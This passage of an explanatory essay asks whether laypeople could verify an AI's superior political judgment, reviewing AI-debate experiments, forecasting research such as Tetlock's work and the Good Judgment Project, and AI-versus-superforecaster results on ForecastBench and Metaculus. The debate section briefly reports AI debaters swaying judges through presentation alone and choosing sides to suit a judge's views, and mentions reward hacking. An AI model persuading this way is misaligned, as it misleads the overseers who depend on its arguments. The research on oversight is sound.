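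Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with 507 people and questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose the participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. For comparison, some participants questioned a single AI adviser that defended either the right or the wrong answer.

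*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The table gives the share of correct judgments in both studies. Guessing would score 50%.

| Study | Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
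|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Debate | 63% | 70% |
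| Rahman and colleagues | People | Single adviser | 61% | 60% |

Debate helped the human judges in both studies, while a single adviser did not. One reason is that an opponent protects judges who are already right from being misled. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the correct answer ended up wrong about half the time when a single adviser argued for a falsehood. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier experiments, from 2023 and 2024, in which judges were also more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time.

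The improvements are modest, though. After a debate, individual judges in the study by Carro and colleagues were still not much more accurate than a coin toss. Judges who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate did better, and 74% of them were right.

AI judges had mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4's drop may be due to chance, but a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, dropped from 72% to 48%. This matters because people could not themselves judge the millions of answers AI systems give, and would have to leave much of the judging to other models.

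Debate also doesn't remove the influence of style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only how one side presented its case moved human verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points, whether or not it was right.

A superhuman system would be much further ahead of its judges than the models in these experiments were. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker overseer to supervise a stronger AI system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method became less reliable as the system grew stronger. Longer debates may offset some of this loss of reliability. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adding a turn for rebuttal made a deliberately weakened AI judge nearly as accurate as a stronger judge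 without the extra turn.

### From known answers to political questions

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, and one of the two debaters was defending it. In politics, the right answer may be unknown, and both debaters may be wrong. If they share a false assumption, neither will challenge it. Suppose two copies of a model assume that employers have no power to hold wages down. They could argue knowledgeably about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy, and the judge would never hear that it might not destroy any. Using models from different companies would only partly help, because these models share many errors.

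A model's own views can also affect which side wins a debate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro and colleagues (2025) recorded which side AI models favoured on subjective questions, then had the models debate them. The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they already agreed with. If two copies of a left-leaning model debate a tax cut, the case against it may be stronger simply because the model agrees with it. When the models could choose a side, however, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's views rather than their own.

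A debater may also win because the judge's values favour their side. Two judges could fully understand the same debate about the minimum wage and agree about how many people would gain and lose, yet reach opposite verdicts because one cares more about low pay and the other about unemployment. Factual disputes can also be hard to settle by debate, because even if the debaters narrow one down to a single question, such as whether a neighbouring state is a fair comparison, a layperson may be no more able to answer that than the original question.

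Defenders of debate can keep values out of the verdict by asking the judge only about the facts and leaving each citizen to weigh the results. The COVID-19 study suggests that this can work on a politically divisive subject, because debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. But the sceptics also improved by 5 points with a single adviser, and debate's advantage over the adviser was not statistically significant for them.

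Defenders can also use a varied jury to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. Carro and colleagues (2026) had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of different models, but slightly lowered it in panels of copies of one model. A varied jury still can't correct an error that both debaters and all the jurors share.

Even where debate improves people's judgment, it would be a weak way to show that a system outperforms human experts. Suppose a system correctly answers 95% of yes-or-no questions, the best experts answer 90%, and judges reach the right verdict in 70% of debates, regardless of whether the system or the experts were right. The verdicts would match the system's answers 68% of the time and the experts' answers 66% of the time. It would take thousands of debates to distinguish that gap from chance, but far fewer questions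 would be enough if anyone could obtain the true answers.

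## What human forecasters can predict in politics

Anyone can check a political forecast by waiting for the outcome. Since the 1980s, psychologists have asked people to predict which governments would fall, which countries would go to war and how fast economies would grow, and compared their forecasts with what happened. A superhuman forecaster would have to beat the best human results in this research. How clearly it could do so depends on how predictable politics is.

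### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters who say that something "might happen" can hardly be wrong. As Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out, the phrase can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. Researchers therefore ask for a number. They usually score it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − xᵢ)²

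Here fᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions about the state that is considering a higher minimum wage:

| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
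|---|---|---|---|
| Will the legislature pass the rise this year? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Will fewer teenagers have jobs a year later? | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Will the governor lose the next election? | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average is 0.18. The forecaster leaned the right way twice, but the one mistake cost far more than the other two answers together.

The Brier score rewards people for stating the probability they really believe. If an event has a probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

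(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely therefore expects a score of 0.21 for forecasting 70%, 0.25 for forecasting 50% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%. If researchers scored the gap itself instead of its square, the same person would do best by forecasting 100%.

The second term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the forecast. Even someone who knew the true probability was 70% would expect to score 0.21 on this question.

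Good forecasters need two skills. One is calibration, which means that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The other is discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If incumbents win 50 of 100 elections, a forecaster who gives every incumbent a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell safe incumbents from vulnerable ones. Another forecaster gives 80% to half of the incumbents, of whom 40 win, and 20% to the other half, of whom 10 win. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.16 instead of 0.25 (lower is better).

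Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, separate the two skills by splitting the score. Suppose a forecaster gave the probability fₖ to nₖ events, and a share oₖ of those events happened. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² + (1/N) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

The first part is the penalty for poor calibration. The second part shrinks as the forecaster gets better at sorting events into those that nearly always happen and those that rarely do.

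### Tetlock's experts

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people whose work involved predicting politics or the economy. By 2003 he had tested 284 of them, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. Tetlock published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

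Each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. Tetlock's later articles report about 29,000 predictions, while Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) gives 82,361. The larger figure probably includes each of the three outcomes as a separate prediction.

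Gardner and Tetlock summarise the results in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). On average, the experts did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Collins notes that the experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Specialists, however, struggled to beat experts from other fields. Gardner and Tetlock think extra knowledge stops helping much at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. If so, laypeople learn very little about who will forecast well from knowing who is a professor.

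The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview about the book that when they were 90% confident something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

Many journalists have summed up the book by saying that experts are no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Lehrer went further and wrote that a chimp "would have beaten the vast majority of professionals". In the 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues reject this summary and say that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

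The baseline for judging the experts was also harder to beat than a dart-throwing chimp. It assigned each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, which gives a Brier score of 0.22, averaged over the outcomes. A chimp that assigned 100% probability to whichever outcome its dart hit would score 0.44 on average.

An expert can have useful knowledge and still score worse than someone who assigns equal probabilities to every outcome. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions with complete certainty and is right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But a listener who knew about the overconfidence could treat every "certain" as 70% and get useful forecasts.

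The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions favoured random guessing because they were hard and left out absurd options, such as growth of a million per cent. He argued that experts would easily have beaten random guessing on questions with such options. Collins accepts this but thinks the simple rules, which the experts failed to beat, are a fairer comparison.

The better experts differed from the rest in how they thought, not in their politics, qualifications or access to secrets. Tetlock called them foxes and the rest hedgehogs, names he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything and are very sure of their conclusions, while foxes combine many ideas and are more willing to change their minds. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs predicted less accurately than random guessing, and that foxes beat it and sometimes beat the simple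 rules too. When events surprised the experts, foxes shifted their beliefs by 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

Foxes did worse at one exercise. Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then as a long list of detailed scenarios. The probabilities of the scenarios should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 158%, and 209% among the foxes, who could imagine too many ways for things to happen.

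The experts excused their misses by saying that the event had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, or that they had made the right mistake by erring on the side of caution. Hardly anyone offered the near-miss excuse to experts who had made the opposite mistake. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these excuses, but the hedgehogs still did worse. Many experts also misremembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, which a layperson could not have caught without a written record.

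Laypeople are also more likely to hear from overconfident forecasters, who tended to be more prominent in the media, according to the investment research firm CXO Advisory's summary of the book.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had answered quickly and anonymously, with nothing to win, so their results may have understated what people can do. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a tournament to find out. Five research teams recruited forecasters and competed for the best Brier score. In the first two years the forecasters answered more than 200 questions chosen by the intelligence community, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe.

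Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2014 that its best method of combining forecasts beat the other teams by 40%, and beat the simple average of forecasts from its own untrained volunteers, who worked alone, by 60%. These percentages presumably refer to Brier scores, in which case a 60% lead would mean, for example, a score of 0.08 against 0.20. The method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a question that stayed open for 100 days counted 100 times, including the last days, when the answer may have been nearly obvious.

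The project assigned volunteers at random to different conditions, so it could estimate what helped:

- Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%.
- Working in teams or trading in a prediction market added roughly another 10% compared with working alone.
- Better ways of combining forecasts added 35% over a simple average.

The project also credited about 10% of its lead over the other teams to recruiting and keeping better forecasters.

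The best way of combining the forecasts was to average them and then move the average closer to 0% or 100%. This makes sense if people have different reasons for their forecasts, because their agreement is then stronger evidence than any single forecast.

Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. In *Who is good?*, an article inviting readers to join the tournament, Tetlock reports that these teams beat the average of the whole crowd by 65%, the best methods of four competing institutions by 35–60% and two prediction markets by 20–35%. The superforecasters did not fall back towards the average at all from one year to the next, although some experts the project consulted had expected them to once their luck ran out.

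AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* adds that most superforecasters stayed in the top 2%, and that the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters. Luck alone would have produced a correlation of about zero. But skill may not explain all of the superforecasters' success, since they also gained from working together and perhaps from the flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues said they still needed to test how well ordinary forecasters would do with the same title.

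Superforecasters also make finer distinctions between probabilities than most people do. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues studied 888,328 forecasts from the tournament and found that rounding them to a few broad categories made them less accurate. Even the difference between 65% and 70% can be informative when it comes from a good forecaster.

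### Forecasts over 25 years

Most of these questions closed within a few months or years. Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy looked for old ones and found that most were too vague to score or relied on facts that nobody can now check.

Tetlock had collected a few long-range forecasts that he could score. In 1988 and 1997 he asked 47 people in all for the chances that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and the 2023 paper gives the Brier scores. The table also shows how two simple rules would have scored: always predicting no change, and always giving the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

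| Topic | Years ahead | No change | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The experts' scores got worse as their forecasts reached further ahead, partly because more things happen in 25 years than in 5. The simple rules also scored worse, and on nuclear weapons the experts beat them by more at 25 years than at 5.

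A measure of discrimination shows the effect of time more directly. It is the chance that a forecaster rated an event that happened as more likely than one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a later reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that nuclear experts' scores fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while non-experts' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On border questions, forecasters' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and the experts had no advantage.

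The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that it is easier to predict which countries will get nuclear weapons than which borders will change, because a country must meet a few well-defined conditions to get the weapons, while borders change for many reasons that vary from case to case.

The nuclear experts' success is based on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The experts gave them chances of 71–75% over 25 years, and the non-experts gave them 51–54%. But the experts also gave Iran a 52% chance, and it did not declare itself a nuclear power. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, but allowed them only about a minute per country.

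One different event could also have reversed part of the result. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the others put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If somebody had, the experts would have scored worse on the 10- and 25-year forecasts combined (0.85, against 0.73 for the others, where lower is better), and the same forecasts would have been evidence that they were complacent.

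### Whether people are already near the limit

Some political events depend on accidents. Gardner and Tetlock give the example of the Arab uprisings of 2011, which began with the protest of one Tunisian fruit seller. Intelligence analysts had known for years that the region was unstable, but they could not have known which incident would set off a revolt or when. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues more generally that the same situation can lead to several futures, so even a perfect understanding of the present would not reveal which one will happen.

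Research on society gives further reason to doubt how well people can predict politics. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams years of detailed data on thousands of American families from the Fragile Families study. The teams tried to predict outcomes when the children were 15, including their school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Many teams used machine learning, but the best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than a simple four-variable model's.

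Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023) asked teams of social scientists to forecast a year of monthly trends in subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. On average, the scientists did no better than simple statistical rules or the combined guesses of ordinary people. Those who had studied the subject they were forecasting did better than those who hadn't.

Neither result proves that better forecasts are impossible. The Fragile Families data may have left out what mattered most in the children's lives, and the social scientists may have used poor methods.

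The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that geopolitical events have a high "irreducible error", meaning uncertainty that no forecaster could remove, and that human performance is already close to this limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They leave open what counts as meaningful, since a machine might avoid minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

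Evidence from the computer scientist Daniel Reeves could support them. In a 2010 study of sports results and cinema takings, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets were only 3–6% more accurate than simple statistical models. If thousands of people betting their own money could hardly improve on a simple model, there may have been little left to predict.

The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that sport is a bad guide to politics. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a game with a certain winner, but no one does this for wars or elections. On sport, the prediction markets score 0.04 better on the Brier scale than a forecaster who always says 50%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, Alexander puts professional forecasters'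 lead over a similar baseline at 0.13.

The history of forecasting research is also evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. By 2015, the Good Judgment Project had found large improvements in political forecasting by selecting and training volunteers and combining their forecasts. Ten years earlier, a reader of *Expert Political Judgment* could have concluded that nobody would ever forecast politics much better than a simple rule. There may be more such improvements to find. For example, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that human forecasters often rely on judgment where a full analysis would take too long. If so, their errors are partly due to a lack of time, which would not constrain a faster forecaster.

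The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This doesn't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor were right, because they predicted only that AI would not go far beyond people.

Nobody can directly measure the limit on how accurately political events can be forecast, because each event has only one outcome. If a forecaster gave an event a 70% chance and it didn't happen, the true chance might have been 70%, or 10%. Reliably beating human forecasters would show that they are not at the limit. Failing to beat them would be weaker evidence that they are, since another method might succeed.

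### How large a lead could be

ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with people, gives 50 points to a forecaster who always says 50% and 100 to one who is always certain and always right. Superforecasters score 68.9. Harford explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that someone would get the same score by giving 68.9% to each of a list of events that all happened. This corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, where 0 is perfect, so no forecaster could beat the superforecasters by more than 0.097 on the same questions. If 0.09 of that score is irreducible error, even a forecaster who judged every probability perfectly could lead by only 0.007.

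A smaller lead also takes more questions to detect. By the formula for the expected score, a forecaster who knows the true probability p leads one who forecasts f by an average of (f − p)². Suppose a system correctly gives 70% to each of a series of unrelated events, and the best human forecasters say 50%. The system's average lead is 0.04. After 84 questions, that lead should be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If the humans say 65%, the lead is only 0.0025, and reaching the same threshold takes about 1,340 questions.

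Alexander estimated how well the best possible AI might forecast by comparing forecasting with past advances, including computer chess, though he calls the arithmetic rough. For events that happen and that skilled forecasters in a prediction market put at 50%, his estimates of the AI's average forecast range from 54% to 62%. That improvement could be valuable to a government making hundreds of decisions, but a voter who followed a few forecasts would not notice it.

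A small lead in forecasting would not prove that an AI's political judgment is only slightly better than people's. If chance decides most elections, a brilliant analyst and a competent one will have similar forecasting records.

Testers could look for questions where skill matters more. Treisman expects expertise to help most where events follow regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. But testers have to guess in advance which questions those are, and they may leave out questions they think nobody can answer, where a superhuman forecaster might have its largest lead.

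## How well AI systems forecast political events

Until 2025, the best human forecasters clearly beat AI systems. By the end of 2026 the two were about equal, and people disagreed about whether the comparisons were fair and whether any system had surpassed the best humans. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and from contests on Metaculus.

### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

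ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks and scores their forecasts once the outcomes are known. The answers can't be in a model's training data because the events haven't happened yet. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public statistics. One in September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a certain 30-day period. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

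The human scores on ForecastBench come from a single round. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. Current AI systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty.

For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's Brier score. Suppose the market put an event at 70%, a forecaster said 80%, and the event happened. The market scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.04, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well different forecasters did on them. Recent systems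 and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so they are compared indirectly through older models.

ForecastBench reports the result on a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The table shows how the gap closed. The first two rows are Brier scores converted to this index, and the 2024 scores come from ForecastBench (2025), a presentation of the original results.

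| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 69.0 | 65.1 | 3.9 |
| October 2025 | 71.5 | 68.2 | 3.3 |
| March 2026 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 2.7 |
| Autumn 2026 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 0.1 |

The superforecasters' index changes from row to row even though they made no new forecasts, partly because it depends on the average difficulty of all the questions so far. Dominus found that their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder. The gap in any one row is therefore more informative than the change in either column.

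Harford, the source of the autumn scores, also reports that ordinary people average 62.8 and that language models without special tuning score a little over 61. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about an election may therefore get a much worse forecast than the best AI score suggests.

### The finding of likely parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were probably now as accurate as superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

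The institute compared the accuracy of Cassi's system with that of the superforecasters and obtained a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results neither rule out equal accuracy nor prove it.

Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, scoring 76.6 points to their 75.6 in Dominus's figures for August. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while looking up a lot of data helps on dataset questions. But both the AI systems and the superforecasters could see market prices, which some models had copied in the past.

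The institute also reported 17 AI entries above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Early leads there can disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April.

The institute warned that the adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, that the rankings could change as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than superiority. It promised new superforecasts for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in October that people were still gathering human forecasts. In late November, the July announcement was still the institute's main evidence for parity.

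### The dispute over the frozen baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that AI systems were competing against people who had stopped forecasting two years earlier. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. The company had also complained in April that the superforecasters had too little time and too many questions, and that only about eight people answered each question on average. Questions from its own clients usually get at least 16 forecasters.

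Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters looking better than machines, but its objection is reasonable. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, working in teams made volunteers about 10% more accurate. If teamwork helped these superforecasters as much, their Brier score would improve from 0.097 to 0.087 and their index from 68.9 to 70.5, well ahead of the best AI system. The benefit might be smaller because ForecastBench already takes the median of several people's forecasts, which captures some of the advantage of a group.

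AI developers have also had two years to study the kinds of dataset questions ForecastBench uses, which the superforecasters saw for the first time in 2024. However, Dominus found no sign that the superforecasters were unlucky in their mix of market questions, and correcting for it would change their adjusted score by only about 0.0006.

### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids a frozen baseline by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so that a bot couldn't join the team through luck on the 99 used for the comparison. It then combined each team's forecasts into one.

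The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The results up to spring are from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest is from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
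| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, from the p-value of 0.935 |

Bots showed no clear improvement for a year and then nearly caught up with professionals. In July 2026, Good Judgment could still cite these contests as evidence that professionals led by a large margin. The contests no longer supported that claim after 2 September, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result.

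A contest with live human opponents also found AI and human forecasters performing about equally well, which makes the frozen baseline less of a concern. Some concern remains because Metaculus's questions resolve within months, and combining ten people's forecasts is not the same as letting them discuss the questions.

The best individual professionals may still be ahead of the best bots. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and six placed in the top ten. In spring, nine professionals beat every bot. Bots far outnumbered people in the contest, so luck alone should have put bots at the top more often.

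Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest that anyone can enter. On 20 August 2026, while the summer Cup was still running, the bot laertes led with 661 points. The best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who reported these standings and works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares them to exhibition results and does not think they prove that bots are as good as people.

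Rankings in an open contest can also mislead because many entrants answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those 54, so most of the regular participants beat it.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) cites ForecastBench and the Cup as evidence that AI systems now "equal or beat" the best human forecasters. There is good evidence that they equal them, but the evidence that they beat them comes mostly from the Cup, the least controlled of these comparisons.

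### Results on political questions

Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus's spring analysis gives a separate score for politics. ForecastBench divides its results into dataset and market questions, and Metaculus's analysis divides them by the form of the answer. The questions cover a wide range of subjects, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes ForecastBench for including chess players' ratings and Metaculus's contests for including podcast rankings. A system could therefore match superforecasters overall while being better than them at forecasting economic statistics and worse at forecasting politics.

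*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives results by subject. The study tested six models on events from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for news. On 64 political questions from after the models' training, four versions of Claude had Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.219, where lower is better. On 34 geopolitical questions, their scores ranged from 0.102 to 0.229. The best and worst geopolitical scores both came from versions of Claude Opus, and the newer version did worse. About five confident mistakes would account for the difference between them, so the samples are too small to show which subjects AI is good at. The study also has no human forecasts for comparison.

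Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey report in which many superforecasters said that AI excels at data-rich subjects such as weather and finance but struggles with geopolitics, where there is less data and context matters more. The report came out in February 2026, before the results that suggested parity. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. He was impressed that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a Metaculus question.

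The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters were certain it would happen, while the market put the probability in the low 90s (percent) and the AI system was below 90% for a time. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, so this one decision is very weak evidence of who forecasts better.

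### Forecasts of AI progress

Both people and AI systems seem to be bad at forecasting AI itself. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve that year a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Working with Claude, Alpöge found a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November.

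A single miss like this doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Alexander's stronger evidence is that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. But those misses aren't independent, since someone who expects AI to improve slowly will be wrong about many questions at once. Some experts deny that there is a special problem with forecasts of AI progress.

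Forecasts of AI's progress in forecasting have been too cautious. Bastani and colleagues recall that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In March 2026, the trend in ForecastBench's scores projected parity in May 2027, with a range starting in April 2026. Four months later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity.

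A likely reason is that good forecasters rely on how often similar things have happened before, which works poorly when a technology starts doing things it has never done. This matters for politics because governments now have to decide how to regulate AI, and one of their main disagreements is about how fast it will improve.

The Millennium Problem also shows a limit of head-to-head contests. If an AI system and a human team both give an event a 5% chance and it happens, both get a very poor score of about 0.90, but the contest is a draw. A layperson who looked only at who was ahead would not notice that both were wrong.

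### Why parity and slight superiority look alike

Suppose an AI system really is better than the best human team, by 0.01 on the Brier scale. This is about the difference that teamwork might make to the superforecasters' score. On any single question, luck can easily put either side ahead. If the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of independent questions needed to detect the lead is

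n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.01² ≈ 1,800

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it exists. The standard deviation is only illustrative, but even half that value would require about 440 questions.

With 99 questions, as in the spring contest on Metaculus, this superior system would have only about a 10% chance of a statistically significant lead over the human team, and it would score worse than the team about a quarter of the time. A slightly inferior system would also usually show no statistically significant difference from the team.

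Metaculus's own figures lead to a similar conclusion. The spring confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. With that much variation, confirming a real gap of 1.25 points would take roughly 1,650 questions. At three contests a year with 99 shared questions each, that would take more than five years.

ForecastBench has more questions, but only 57 resolved market questions have superforecasts. Cassi's lead on market questions in August was about 0.005 on the Brier scale. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 8,000 questions, assuming the same illustrative standard deviation. There are more dataset questions, but a forecaster can make up to eight forecasts about the same series for different dates, and those forecasts tend to be right or wrong together.

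The evidence therefore suggests that the best AI systems forecast about as well as strong human forecasters on short-range questions about mixed subjects. Nobody has shown that they forecast better, and the argument's second premise, that evidence can show laypeople an AI system is better than humans on checkable questions, remains unproven in practice.

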